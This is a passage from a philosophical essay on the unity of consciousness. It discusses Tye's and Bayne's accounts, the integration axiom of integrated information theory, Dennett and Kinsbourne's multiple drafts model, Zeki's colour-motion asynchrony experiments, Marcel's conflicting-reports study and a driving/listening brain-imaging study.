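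Michael Tye denies that there are separate experiences to unite. According to Bayne, Tye thinks a person has a single experience lasting from one period of unconsciousness to the next. "Hearing the song" and "feeling the wheel" are then partial descriptions of Mary's single experience, just as a walk can be brisk and noisy without containing a brisk walk and a noisy walk. For Tye, unity holds between the things she experiences, such as the loudness of the song and the warmth of the wheel, because they belong to one content. Bayne objects that if Mary has a headache in the morning and another in the evening, it is natural to say she has had two headache experiences. Tye can call these two stages of one experience, but Bayne thinks such stages are just experiences under a different name.

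### Tye's regress

Tye also argues that treating unity as a relation between experiences leads to an infinite regress. *Phenomenal Unity* sets out the argument, which goes like this when applied to Mary:

1. Suppose that hearing the song and feeling the warmth are two experiences, and that a relation of unity joins them.
2. Mary must experience this relation, or there would be nothing it is like for the two experiences to be unified.
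3. So there is an experience of the relation, with a character of its own.
4. This extra experience must be unified with the hearing and the feeling, which takes another relation of unity.
5. Mary must experience that relation too, and so on without end.
6. So unity is not a relation between experiences.

In *How to solve the problem of phenomenal unity*, Wiese treats this as the counterpart in experience of a regress associated with the philosopher F. H. Bradley. If a relation is one more item alongside the things it relates, it seems to need a further relation to connect it to them.

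Bayne rejects the claim that Mary must experience the relation. He argues that unity is a manner of having experiences, so it can affect what it is like to have them without being another thing she experiences. Mary can have the hearing and the feeling separately or together. Similarly, two piano notes sound different when struck together than when struck in turn, but striking them together doesn't add a third note. This is a good reply because it challenges an assumption of Tye's argument, that only something experienced can make a difference to experience. Bayne adds that Tye faces a similar regress. If loudness and warmth belong to one content, there should be a difference between experiencing them together and apart, and Tye would have to explain that difference without adding togetherness to the content.

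Tye has another regress argument, about the total experience. If Mary's auditory experience is unified with her total experience, it seems that something larger must include both, but nothing is larger than the total. Bayne replies that every whole counts as a part of itself, so the total experience already includes both. Similarly, writing the first sentence of a book is part of writing the book, and no larger act has to join them.

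Treating unity as a manner of experiencing makes it harder to say how introspection reveals it. Bayne concedes that we can't attend to the relation itself. Tye goes further, comparing experiences to transparent sheets of glass. On his view, when Mary tries to attend to her experiences, she finds only the things she is experiencing, so she isn't aware of the experiences as unified. Bayne answers that she can still know *that* she experiences the song and the warmth together, and that these contents couldn't be together unless the experiences carrying them were. But Tye can agree that she experiences them together and explain this by a single experience with a single content. So even if Mary's unity judgement is right, she can't tell from it which of the three accounts is correct.

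### What a failure of unity would be

The divided Mary's feeling of warmth is cut off from what she sees and hears. On Bayne's account, she has two separate experiences and no total experience that contains them both. On Tye's account, she has two experiences where she would normally have one, and the warmth belongs to the content of one while the street and the song belong to the content of the other. On Dainton's account, the warmth is not co-conscious with anything else she experiences.

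The differences matter more if experience could be partly unified. Suppose the song is unified with the street and the warmth, but the street and the warmth are not unified with each other. Dainton can easily describe this case, whether or not it could happen, as one where the relation holds between two of the pairs and not the third. In Bayne's terms, two larger experiences overlap, and the hearing of the song is part of both. Tye doesn't recognise a separate hearing that two experiences could share, so he would apparently have to say that Mary has two experiences and the song appears in each, which looks like complete division with some of the content repeated.

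How we count experiences can also settle in advance whether consciousness is unified. Bayne counts them by subject, time and phenomenal property, so one person can't have two exactly similar experiences at the same moment. Mendelovici argues that this makes the unity thesis too easy to defend. If someone had two streams of consciousness, each could presumably include an exactly similar experience of a trumpet. Bayne's method rules that out, so a defender could dismiss almost any alleged case of division without looking at the evidence. Bayne uses this argument only against one interpretation of split-brain patients, but Mendelovici thinks its mere availability is a problem for a thesis that is supposed to be open to empirical refutation.

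Mendelovici suggests counting experiences by stream instead of by subject, but notes that this would be circular if we had to define streams in terms of experiences. If the suggestion works, one person could have matching experiences in two streams, and Bayne would have to answer every alleged case with evidence about the people concerned, as he does in most of the book.

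## Unity as an axiom of integrated information theory

Bayne treats the unity thesis as a claim that evidence about particular people could refute. Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) start from a claim about unity, the integration axiom, that they regard as irrefutable. This and four other axioms state that every conceivable experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, is unitary, has a definite boundary and has a structure. They infer from these properties what a physical system must be like to be conscious. How much the integration axiom can support depends on what it means, and its wording has changed.

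### From interdependent parts to a single whole

Giulio Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch gave an early version of the axiom in *Consciousness* (2014), where they wrote that each experience is "irreducible to non-interdependent components". In their examples, a person sees a whole visual scene, not its left side independently of its right. Seeing the word HONEYMOON in the middle of a blank page is more than seeing HONEY on the left plus MOON on the right, and seeing a red triangle is more than seeing a grey triangle plus a disembodied red. In the same year, Oizumi and colleagues used the word SONO, Italian for "I am", which a reader sees as more than SO and NO. By 2016, as Bayne quotes them, Tononi and his colleagues were describing an experience as a set of phenomenal distinctions that are "bound together in various ways" and can't be reduced to subsets independent of one another.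 A *phenomenal distinction* is anything a person can pick out within an experience, such as a colour, a sound or a region of space.

These examples illustrate different kinds of unity. HONEY and MOON combine into a word with its own meaning, and red and a triangle combine into a red triangle, so these are cases of representational unity. The two sides of a room needn't combine this way. Seeing a door on the left and a window on the right may just be seeing both together, which is phenomenal unity. Someone could accept that every experience has phenomenal unity but deny that every experience has representational unity.

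In IIT 4.0, published in 2023, Albantakis and colleagues dropped the requirement of interdependence, along with the examples of the triangle and the words HONEY and MOON. An experience is now a whole that doesn't reduce to separate experiences. Their example is waking up and seeing a white wall, a bed and one's own body, without experiencing the left side separately from the right. The axiom now concerns whether one experience is several, rather than how the contents of an experience depend on one another. On this wording, HONEY and MOON could be unrelated and still belong to one experience, as long as someone sees them together.

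The 2023 wording appears almost unchanged in Tononi and Boly's *Integrated Information Theory* (2025) and in *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review by Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues of common misunderstandings of the theory. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, put more weight on what the whole contains. They call an experience a "structured whole" made up of distinctions and the relations that bind them. Such an experience is quite unlike the mind that Descartes described, which had no parts. The song and the warmth are components of Mary's experience at the traffic light, and the axiom rules out only that she is having two separate experiences.

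Grasso and colleagues also specify that in IIT "an experience" always means the shortest moment of experiencing, which Tononi and Koch put at about a hundred milliseconds. Such a moment can include a feeling of succession, as when Mary hears one note as following another, but it isn't itself a succession of feelings. So under IIT a person has a great many experiences between waking up and falling asleep, where Tye counts only one. The axiom applies to each of them but doesn't specify what connects one to the next.

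### The defence by contradiction

Albantakis and colleagues argue that nobody who understands the axiom can refute it. Anyone who tries to conceive of an experience that isn't unitary ends up conceiving of two experiences, each of which is unitary. Written out in full, the argument seems to be this:

1. Suppose that a single experience is not unitary.
2. Then its contents fall into at least two groups, and there is nothing it is like to have both groups together.
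3. If there is nothing it is like to have two groups of contents together, they belong to different experiences.
4. So the supposed single experience is really two or more experiences, each of them unitary.
5. This contradicts the supposition, so every single experience is unitary.

The argument depends on its third step, which is a rule for counting experiences. A similar argument proves that the sea never cuts an island in two, because land divided by sea would count as two islands. That argument is sound and holds for every possible island, but it doesn't show how many islands there are in Japan, and a sailor who had gone all the way round one of them couldn't conclude that there were no others.

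The axiom has the same limits. Both of the divided Mary's experiences pass IIT's test, so the defence succeeds for each experience but does not establish how many experiences a person has at once.

The counting rule is also less obvious if experience can be partly unified, with the song joined to both the street and the warmth, but the street and the warmth not joined to each other. We could describe this as two overlapping experiences or as one partly unified experience. The argument depends on the first description but contains no reason to prefer it.

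Tononi and Boly defend the axiom with a different example. If I try to conceive of an experience with seemingly independent parts, such as a flash and a bang, I conceive of a "flashbang", which is a whole. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) use the same example in *Only what exists can cause*, an essay on free will that they have since revised. In this example, the attempt to imagine disunity produces one experience, whereas in the 2023 version it produced two. The versions are compatible, since the flash and the bang form one whole if they are together and two if they aren't. But because both results count as confirmation of the axiom, no result could have counted against it.

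IIT's proponents deny that space, unlike unity, is essential to experience. Almost all human experience seems spread out in space, but they argue that we can conceive of an experience that consists only of a smell, without thinking of it as spatial. Trying to conceive of a divided experience, however, reintroduces unity. They are right about this difference, but it likely arises because our concept of *an* experience includes a rule about which contents go together and no rule about space. The unity axiom would then be true, but only as a claim about how we count experiences.

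Tononi and Boly add that I can't conceive of an experience whose left side I have and whose right side someone else has. Tononi and colleagues explain that "me" here means only the subject of the experience, not a separate entity that does the experiencing, so mentioning people doesn't make the claim stronger. On that understanding, each experience comes with its own "me". If a brain produced one experience of the left side of a room and another of the right, there would be two subjects, and they would still share no experience. We therefore can't use the example to determine whether any brain is like this.

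IIT's proponents think a brain can support more than one experience. According to Tononi and Boly, a waking brain contains one large conscious system and many tiny ones outside it. Each tiny system would feel like hardly anything, so they don't count it as conscious in any meaningful way. In dreamless sleep, the large system breaks up into many tiny ones. On their theory, an axiom couldn't settle how many experiences there are in Mary's brain, because that depends on how her neurons affect one another.

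The exclusion axiom looks better suited to ruling out extra experiences. In the 2014 version, Tononi and Koch wrote that consciousness is "singular", meaning that no second experience is superimposed on the one I am having, whether with less in it, such as one without colour, or with more, such as one that includes an alarm bell I can't hear because I am dreaming. Barrett and colleagues still understand exclusion this way. They consider it a reasonable assumption but point out that, unlike the other axioms, it isn't obvious from introspection. Exclusion also conflicts with Bayne's view that Mary's hearing of the song is an experience nested inside her total experience.

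Even this version seems compatible with the divided Mary. In its examples, one experience contains another, but her feeling of warmth neither contains her seeing and hearing nor is contained in it. The wording in IIT 4.0, that an experience is "definite", or *this* whole, is weaker still. Tononi and Boly defend it just as they defend integration, by saying that an experience with less in it would be that smaller whole, which again describes each experience on its own.

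### Contents that have nothing to do with each other

Many ordinary moments don't seem very unified. A person can watch a sunset while thinking about democracy, or have racing, unconnected thoughts. IIT's proponents answer that unrelated contents are still experienced together. When a film's sound is out of sync with its picture, the mismatch is so noticeable because the viewer hears a word while seeing a closed mouth. The features of a face painted by Picasso don't fit together, but a viewer has to see them in one experience to notice that they don't. In the same way, a person's feeling of being fragmented is part of a single experience.

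This is a good answer on the 2023 wording. It separates being related from being experienced together, and only the second is relevant to the axiom. It wouldn't have worked nearly as well on the 2014 wording, because the sunset and the thought about democracy don't seem to be interdependent.

However, this answer covers only fragmentation that somebody feels. If Mary's warmth were cut off from everything else, no experience of hers would include both the warmth and the song, so neither of her experiences would feel fragmented. Like Brentano's argument about comparing a sound with a colour, the example of the film applies only to contents that someone compares. IIT's proponents have shown that a person who reports feeling scattered is not a counterexample to unity, but experience might still be divided in a way that nobody feels.

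### Bayne's three readings

Bayne published his critique in 2018, when the older wording was still current. He argues that each of IIT's axioms is either self-evident but too weak to constrain a theory of consciousness, or strong enough to constrain one but open to reasonable doubt. His simplest example is the axiom of information, which says that each experience is the particular way it is, something also true of any object, such as a toaster. For integration, he considers three things the axiom could mean.

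The examples of SONO and the red triangle suggest that any two experiences a subject has at the same time must be representationally unified. Bayne gives two counterexamples. People with associative agnosia, a disorder that can follow brain damage, see the features and parts of an object but can't put them together into a whole object. A healthy person can also hear birdsong while feeling a dull pain in their calves, without the song and the pain combining into anything. Bayne adds that even if the contents of human experience always did combine, that would be no reason to think they must combine in every possible experience.

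Perhaps the axiom means instead that the contents of an experience depend on one another for their existence. Bayne calls this relation *gestalt unity*, a term he borrows from Dainton. Two experiences have it if each requires the other, even though neither content entails the other. If everything in an experience were related this way, I couldn't have had this pain without this birdsong. Bayne objects that two people could then share one kind of experience only if they shared all of them. But psychologists who study shape perception assume that people in very different moods can see the same shape.

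This reading has defenders among philosophers in Husserl's tradition, who complain that IIT leaves the relevant kind of whole unclear. A table's parts stay what they are when the table is taken apart, but a fly-half is a fly-half only because of her role in a rugby team. On their view, an experience is more like the team. One of their examples comes from Aron Gurwitsch, who combined Husserl's phenomenology with Gestalt psychology. Rubin's figure looks like either a white vase or two black faces, and the border between black and white looks like the edge of the vase when the vase stands out and like the outline of the faces when they do. Maurice Merleau-Ponty similarly held that the blue of a woolly rug wouldn't be the same blue if the rug weren't woolly. He also said that a bell tower looks smaller and farther away when we can see the fields and hills in front of it more clearly, even if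 we aren't paying attention to them.

These examples weaken Bayne's objection. Psychologists who study shape perception need people's experiences to be similar, but not identical. But the examples show only that some contents depend on certain others, as the look of the border depends on which figure stands out. They give no reason to think that the pain in my calves depends on the birdsong. A claim that needs this much argument and is still doubtful isn't an axiom in IIT's sense.

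The same phenomenologists think IIT includes too little about the act of experiencing. Their example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that can be seen in two ways. Viewers who imagine looking down at it tend to see one face in front, and viewers who imagine looking up at it tend to see the other. The drawing can also flip against a viewer's will, which changes how they are looking. The phenomenologists conclude that the act and its content shape each other, and that both belong to one integrated whole. The cube does show that each influences the other, but influence is weaker than unity, since two people in a conversation also influence each other.

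Finally, the axiom might mean that no experience can be built out of simpler experiences. This view is called phenomenal holism, and James used his example of the twelve men to argue for something very close to it. Atomists think that a total experience consists of simpler experiences joined by some relation. Bayne accepts a restricted form of holism, so he offers no counterexample here, but he objects that holism isn't self-evident. Atomists and holists can agree about how experience seems, because they disagree about what produces it, and we can't learn that by introspection. Even if holism is true of human experience, it might not be true of every possible experience.

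The 2023 wording doesn't fit any of these readings well. It is closer to the claim that there is something it is like to have all the contents of an experience together, which Bayne's counterexamples don't refute. A person with agnosia may see all the disconnected parts at once, and the birdsong and the pain can belong to one experience without combining. But IIT's proponents then face the other side of the dilemma. If the axiom follows from the way we count experiences, any theory of consciousness can accept it, including one on which Mary has three experiences at the same time. The axiom constrains theories only when IIT's proponents infer from it that the physical basis of an experience must also be irreducible to its parts. Tononi and Boly accept that this physical claim, unlike the axiom, can be denied without absurdity.

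### What introspection can show about an octopus

In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, Mørch suggests that experiments could help to show whose introspective judgements are correct. Mørch argues that IIT needs axioms as well, because we can test a theory of consciousness only where we can already tell who is conscious, which means in responsive people and closely related animals. To reach conclusions about unresponsive patients, distantly related species or artificial intelligence, we need a principle that links consciousness to something observable, and we can't check that principle by observation in those cases. Mørch concludes that any science of consciousness that covers them must rest partly on reflection, so IIT's reliance on it is not a special weakness.

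Bayne answers that introspection can tell him what his experience is like. It might also tell him which features his experience must have, and perhaps even which features all human experience must have, but he struggles to see how it could tell him about every possible experience. Unity is his main example. Even if introspection showed that human experience is always unified, he doubts that it would give us any reason to say the same of an octopus. He suggests that human beings may be "outliers in the cosmos of consciousness". He adds that IIT's proponents should be especially careful about generalising from human beings, because their theory implies that consciousness is very widespread. Mørch agrees that this is a difficult issue, and that IIT has to presuppose that introspection reveals the nature of consciousness as such.

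Bayne's objection is strong, but it is an objection to the unity thesis. An octopus that had two separate experiences at once would refute that thesis but, like the two-headed Cerberus, it wouldn't refute the integration axiom, because the axiom doesn't specify how many experiences an octopus has. We would have to study the animal's nervous system and behaviour to find that out.

Experiments are also unlikely to provide the support Mørch hopes for. In the best-known ones, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record its electrical response. The response is varied and spreads widely in conscious people, but in deep sleep and under anaesthesia it is much more uniform and stays close to the point of stimulation. Barrett and colleagues think these results support the integration axiom, but say that weaker versions of IIT, and arguably some rival theories, can explain them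 equally well. More importantly here, the experiments compare conscious people with unconscious people, not people who have one experience with people who have two.

Klein's reply to Bayne tries to rescue IIT, though Klein has never found the theory very attractive. Klein proposes that the axioms define a class of models, and also points out an inconsistency. IIT's proponents have said that even a photodiode, a simple light sensor, may be minimally conscious, but a photodiode has no components, so it has nothing to integrate. This is a problem for the 2014 wording. The newer wording may avoid it, because an experience with only one component couldn't be reduced to separate experiences, and Barrett and colleagues say that IIT allows experiences of this kind.

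Klein also allows a model to fit the world loosely. Dry spaghetti is similar enough to a Euclidean line for geometry to be useful. Klein thinks IIT's weak point has always been connecting its models to data about the brain.

Bayne replies that somebody still has to choose between models, since different models will imply that different patients, animals and machines are conscious. IIT's proponents assume that introspection is compatible with only one model. Without that assumption they need another way to choose, and Bayne thinks the best is to treat consciousness as a natural kind, like gold or water. Bayne's example is hepatitis. Doctors noticed that certain symptoms tended to occur together, looked for a cause and found several viruses. They can now diagnose the disease by testing for them. Consciousness researchers would similarly start with the signs that usually accompany consciousness,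 find out which cluster together and look for the mechanism responsible. The signs could include how experience is related to attention, working memory and the control of behaviour.

On this approach, unity would be a typical feature of human consciousness that a good theory should explain. Bayne counts it in IIT's favour that the theory seems to offer a natural explanation of unity, while many other theories offer none. But unity wouldn't have to be universal. A creature might be conscious without having unified experience, just as a disease can occur without one of its usual symptoms, and such a case could help researchers identify the mechanism.

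Mørch raises a problem for this method too. Whatever mechanism researchers find in human beings will belong to many kinds at once. Some of these kinds will include only brains like ours, while others will also include distant species and artificial intelligence. The method gives us no way to decide which kind matters. Bayne agrees "wholeheartedly" that this is a serious challenge. His alternative avoids an unjustified generalisation from human introspection, but we can't yet use it to reach a conclusion about the octopus.

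### Revising an irrefutable claim

In 2025, critics complained that IIT's proponents had revised axioms that were supposed to be irrefutable. The complaint was part of a wider dispute about whether IIT is scientific. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argued that it is not, because nobody could test its core claims even in principle.

IIT's proponents have reworded the axioms of integration and exclusion, and have moved the existence of experience out of the list of five to make it a more basic starting point. They have also disagreed about how settled the list is. In 2014 Oizumi and colleagues wrote that the axioms cannot be doubted. A year later Tononi and Koch wrote that it remained open whether the five axioms were valid, complete and independent of one another. Albantakis and colleagues take the current list to be complete.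 Tononi and Boly do too, but they describe the axioms as the result of an attempt by people who can introspect and reason to find a good explanation. A defender can reply that an axiom is an insight each person has to confirm for themselves, and that someone may have the insight before finding the best words for it.

That would be a good reply if the two versions of the integration axiom differed only in wording. But birdsong and aching calves are evidence against the 2014 version and not against the 2023 version, so the two make different claims. Perhaps Tononi and his colleagues meant the newer claim all along, as their example of the left and right sides of a scene suggests. Even so, they presented as self-evident a statement that an ordinary moment seems to contradict. Husserl's reversal about the pure ego raised the same difficulty, which is that people who study experience with great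 care can be confident that something is evident in it and still be wrong about what it is.

One way out is to stop calling these claims axioms. In the discussion on The Brains Blog, Garrett Mindt suggested treating them as "defeasible characteristics" of experience, which researchers would use to guide their theories and give up if the evidence went against them. Very little of IIT's day-to-day research would have to change. But the claim that *every* experience is a whole, including those of creatures whose experience no human can introspect, would then need a defence that doesn't assume it is irrefutable.

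## The view that one mind has many experiences at once

The integration axiom allows a person to have several experiences at the same time, as long as each is a whole. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that healthy people do. Different parts of the brain process colour, movement and sound, and they don't all finish at the same time. These philosophers and neuroscientists see no reason to expect experience to be more unified than the processes behind it.

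### No finishing line in the brain

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argue against a picture they call the Cartesian Theater, in which everything a person experiences comes together at one place in the brain. Descartes thought signals from the senses had to reach the pineal gland before the mind could become conscious of them. Hardly anyone believes in such a place now, but Dennett and Kinsbourne think scientists still rely on the picture whenever they ask exactly when something becomes conscious.

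Suppose someone watches a firework explode. The light reaches them before the sound does, but the brain takes longer to process light. Ernst Pöppel compared how quickly people press a button in response to each, and calculated that the two differences cancel out at about ten metres. His calculation uses the button press as the end point. To work out when the person *experienced* the flash and the bang, we would need an end point inside the brain, and there are many candidates. The flash could reach one area before the bang and another area after it. Dennett and Kinsbourne see nothing that would make arrival at one of these areas, rather than another, the moment of experience.

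Dennett and Kinsbourne propose a *multiple drafts* model. Various parts of the brain register that something has appeared, then its shape, its colour, its motion and finally what it is. Once one part has registered the colour, no later part has to detect it again. Over the next few hundred milliseconds, other processes add to these contents, revise them or let them fade. Asking people what they saw probes this activity, and asking at a different moment may produce a different answer, but no draft is the official record of what they experienced.

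Their main example is an illusion called colour phi. If two spots of light flash one after the other, a short distance apart, people see a single spot moving across the gap. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau tried it in 1976. People who saw a red spot and then a green one reported a single moving spot that abruptly turned green about halfway across, and they could use a pointer to mark where it changed. The brain had no information about the second spot's colour until that spot appeared, so it can't have produced the green half of the journey before then.

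Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two ways this could happen, using a green spot that appears 200 milliseconds after the red one:

- **Delayed experience.** The brain holds back the red spot until the green one arrives and fills in the movement between them. Only then does the person experience anything. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "Stalinesque", after show trials staged for an audience.
- **Revised memory.** The person experiences a red spot and then a green spot, with no movement. A fraction of a second later, the brain replaces the memory of this with a memory of a moving spot. They call this "Orwellian", after the ministry in *1984* that rewrites history.

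Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the delayed-experience and revised-memory accounts differ only in words, and that there is no fact about which of them is true. Asking people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot would not decide between the accounts. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect people to press it equally quickly whether or not a green spot follows, and too quickly for experience to be delayed by 200 milliseconds. That would seem to support revised memory, but a defender of delayed experience can reply that people detect the red spot unconsciously and press the button before they experience it. People's own reports can't decide the matter either, because by the time they can say anything, they would sincerely report the same moving spot on both accounts.

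Many philosophers would resist this last step. They would argue that an experience that lasted a tenth of a second and left no trace would still have been like something for the person, even if nobody could ever find out. Dennett and Kinsbourne would answer that the two accounts already match on everything that happens in the brain and everything the person says and believes, so there is nothing left on which they could differ. That answer will persuade only someone who already doubts that there are any further facts about experience.

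Even if they are right, colour phi doesn't show that anyone has several experiences at once, because neither account involves two simultaneous, unconnected experiences. If there is no fact about what someone experiences within a particular fifth of a second, there may also be no fact about how many experiences they have in that time, which is equally a problem for the view that they have many and the view that they have one. The uncertainty also covers only a few hundred milliseconds, and Mary hears the song and feels the warm wheel for much longer.

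The absence of a Cartesian Theater is even weaker evidence that one mind has many experiences at once. A process spread across the brain could support a single experience, just as an orchestra gives a single performance though no one player performs all of it. Dennett and Kinsbourne say that the brain must be able to bind and compare separate contents, and deny only that it does so in one place.

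### Colour before motion

The neuroscientist Semir Zeki concludes more definitely that a person looking at a scene has several visual consciousnesses. Most of his evidence comes from experiments on timing. Konstantinos Moutoussis and Zeki reported the first of these in *A direct demonstration of perceptual asynchrony in vision* (1997). They showed people a pattern of squares that alternated between red and green and between upward and downward motion. Both changes happened at the same rate, but the experimenters varied the lag between them. People had to say which colour went with which direction.

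Moutoussis (2012), in *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention*, reports that people paired each colour with the direction of motion that had been on the screen about a tenth of a second earlier. Moutoussis and Zeki's explanation is that people see a new colour before they see a new direction. If red squares moving up turn green and start moving down at the same instant, people briefly see green squares moving up, although no such squares were shown. People made the same error when the colour and the motion belonged to different objects. Zeki (2015), in *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, estimates that people see colour about 80 milliseconds before motion and 40 milliseconds before orientation.

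In *Clive Bell’s “Significant Form” and the neurobiology of aesthetics*, Zeki argues from these results that visual consciousness is spread out in space, because separate areas of the brain process colour, form and motion, and in time, because people become conscious of these attributes at different times. He concludes that there are several visual consciousnesses, which he and Andreas Bartels call *microconsciousnesses*. According to *Quantized visual awareness*, they also argue that the brain produces each attribute independently, because some people have lost the ability to see colour and others the ability to see motion.

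The timing effect seems to be real, although it depends on the task. *Revisiting the color-motion asynchrony* (Huang, Su and Zhou, 2023) found that many earlier pairing studies had tested five people or fewer, and that some had found no effect or the opposite one. One suspicion was that people notice first whichever feature they attend to. Huang and colleagues therefore tested 28 people on two versions of the task. In one, moving dots changed colour and then changed direction, and people judged which direction had lasted longer in the new colour. In the other, the dots changed direction first and people judged the colours. Colour seemed to change early in both versions, but the effect was stronger when people judged direction.

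But when Huang and colleagues asked people directly which change came first, the answers showed no overall bias towards colour. People answered faster when colour really had changed first, and Huang and colleagues count this as support for the effect. But in their own model of the decision, the faster answers come from a lower threshold, meaning that people settled for less evidence, which is different from seeing the colour sooner.

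Moutoussis describes an experiment by Derek Arnold and his colleagues that tested for the lag without asking people to pair colours with motions. After people watch a rotating pattern for a while, a still pattern seems to turn the other way. Experimenters can tie this after-effect to colour by making the pattern turn one way when it is red and the other way when it is green. The after-effect showed the same lag between colour and motion as the pairing task did, so the lag is hard to dismiss as a mistake in reporting.

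The cause of this lag is less certain. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* points out that the response times of visual areas in macaque monkeys differ by no more than 20 milliseconds, much less than the lag people report. Moutoussis can reply that an area's first response needn't be the moment a person becomes aware of anything. But this reply makes it harder to identify a separate consciousness with activity in a separate area.

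Others deny that an event has to seem to happen at the moment the brain finishes processing it. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare the brain to the British Empire before the telegraph. In 1815 British troops fought a battle at New Orleans fifteen days after diplomats in Belgium had signed a truce. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine a commander in Calcutta who hears about the battle before he hears about the truce. He can still work out the correct order because the letters are dated. If the brain marks the times of events in a similar way, people might pair colours and directions wrongly because the marks are inaccurate, even if they become aware of both at the same time. Moutoussis finds this speculative. Nobody has found the marks or the mechanism that reads them, and he doesn't see how the brain could determine when something happened in the outside world.

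Even if people do become aware of colour before motion, Zeki's conclusion doesn't follow, because the unity thesis concerns experiences that occur at the same time. Someone who sees green now and the downward motion 80 milliseconds later may well see both together from then on.

People's errors in pairing colour with direction seem to require some unity. Someone who mistakenly sees green squares moving up still sees a colour and a direction *together*. If the colour belonged to one consciousness and the direction to another, with nothing joining them, it would be unclear what people were doing when they paired them. Zeki suggests that the brain binds these attributes after perception, outside the visual areas. The pairing could then be a later judgement about two separate experiences, but in that case we can't tell from the experiment whether people saw the colour and the direction together.

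Lo and Zeki (2014), in *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, found a lag between two kinds of motion as well. When dots on one side alternated between moving up and down, and dots on the other side between moving up and right, people saw the changes between up and right sooner. The same visual areas process both. If a difference in timing is enough for a separate consciousness, these people had two consciousnesses of motion, which is hard to believe. If it isn't, Zeki needs another reason to think that colour and motion each have their own.

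It is also doubtful whether each attribute could have a consciousness of its own. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* argues that people cannot be conscious of a form without also being conscious of some surface property, such as its colour, but can be conscious of a diffuse colour without any form. Husserl similarly said that a colour has to spread over some area. The paper's argument is a good objection to a separate consciousness of form, but not to a separate consciousness of colour.

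The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie apply the idea to all of consciousness. In their 1998 paper *The Disunity of Consciousness*, they argue that a person's experience at any moment is an aggregate of many elements, each produced by a different mechanism in the brain. Mary's experience of the song would be separate from her experience of the warm wheel, and the two would come from different places. O'Brien and Opie think her experience seems unified because its elements agree. For example, she hears the song coming from where she sees the radio.

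Bayne could accept nearly all of this. He agrees that Mary has many experiences, and nothing in his view requires one mechanism to produce them all. He disagrees with O'Brien and Opie about whether there is something it is like for Mary to have them together. If there is, their aggregate is phenomenally unified, whatever produced it. Otherwise, agreement between its elements can't unify it. Mary's passenger also hears the song coming from where Mary sees the radio, and that doesn't unify the passenger's hearing with Mary's seeing.

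### Conflicting reports of one light

In an experiment Anthony Marcel published in 1993, people seemed to disagree with themselves about a single, very simple experience. On each trial, as Marcel (1994) explains in *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?*, people heard two tones a second apart and had to indicate whether a very faint light had come on between them. They always knew where the light would be. They answered "yes" or "no" in three ways, by blinking, by pressing a button with a forefinger and by speaking. In some blocks of trials, Marcel asked them to report whether they were aware of the light, and in others to guess whether it had come on, even if they were not aware of it.

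Ten people gave all three responses on every trial, as fast as they could. In the later blocks of reporting, they answered "yes" this often:

| Response | When the light came on | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Blink | 77.5% | 30% |
| Finger | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Voice | 57.5% | 40% |

On at least a fifth of the trials with a light, people blinked to say that they had seen it but failed to say so aloud. They didn't notice that they were contradicting themselves unless Marcel let them take their time responding. The pattern also appeared when they gave only one kind of response in each block, so having to do three things at once didn't cause it.

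People made fewer correct detections and more false alarms when they answered aloud. Being more careful about what they said can't explain this, because it would have reduced false alarms too. Speaking was a less accurate way of reporting the light, but not in general. When people were guessing, all three responses were more accurate and the differences between them nearly disappeared. People then detected the light 87.5% of the time by blinking and 80% by speaking.

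Marcel distinguishes experiencing something from *reflexive consciousness*, which is attending to one's own experience. He suggests that reflexive consciousness is what divides, and he doesn't conclude that people both saw the light and didn't see it. The reflexive consciousness that controls the blink may have better access to the visual experience than the one that controls the voice. If so, there could be a single experience of the light and two separate acts of noticing it. This would still be a counterexample to the unity thesis if each act of noticing were itself an experience, because there would be nothing it was like to have both.

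The results don't show that there were two such acts. A person might have formed one uncertain judgement about the light, which took a moment to develop, and the blink, the finger and the voice might have reflected it at different stages. On the multiple drafts model, this is what we should expect from three probes. It also fits the finding that people noticed the contradictions when they had more time. The blink might also have reflected information that wasn't conscious. Marcel's guessing results suggest that people had such information, and he allows that it contributes to reports. A conflict between reports is a failure of access unity, and Bayne and Chalmers argue that experiences can be phenomenally unified without access unity.

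Marcel mentions other findings that make ordinary experience look less unified. If a written word appears very briefly, followed immediately by another image so that people can't study it, they may become conscious of its meaning, which word it is, or whether it is in capitals, but only one of these at a time. This is a surprising limit on how much people experience at a glance, but it doesn't threaten unity, because someone who is conscious only of the meaning still has one experience, with little in it.

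### Driving with the radio on

Many drivers have arrived somewhere remembering the conversation or the music but not the journey. Osborn and Blackmore (2006) collected accounts of this and found that it happens mostly to experienced drivers on familiar routes. These drivers may have driven unconsciously, been conscious of the road but forgotten it at once, or had two streams of consciousness, one for the road and another for the music.

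In *Functional split brain in a driving/listening paradigm*, Sasai, Boly, Tononi and colleagues (2016) looked for signs of a split in healthy people. Thirteen people drove through a virtual road system while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Some of the time they listened to a GPS voice giving directions, and some of the time to a radio show of news extracts. Driving and listening activated different brain networks, and the researchers measured how far the two worked together.

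One of their measures compared two predictions of what the networks would do next, one treating them as a single system and the other as two independent systems. The joint prediction was clearly better with the GPS voice but no better with the radio, so by this measure the networks had zero integration in the radio condition. Sasai and colleagues suggest that one brain may sometimes support two independent "functional streams", much as it seems to in patients whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected.

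In UW-Madison's press release *Your brain while driving*, Tononi considers three possibilities: the drivers had a single stream of consciousness with most of their attention on the radio, they drove unconsciously, or their consciousness divided. He doesn't say that it divided, and the published paper says only that the result is "at least compatible with a split in consciousness". Tononi takes a split seriously even though he is one of the main defenders of the integration axiom, but the axiom does allow it.

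In *Do We All Have Split Brains?*, the blogger Neuroskeptic points out that another brain region might combine information from both networks. The researchers would then have measured a separation between two sources of experience, but the experience itself could still be unified.

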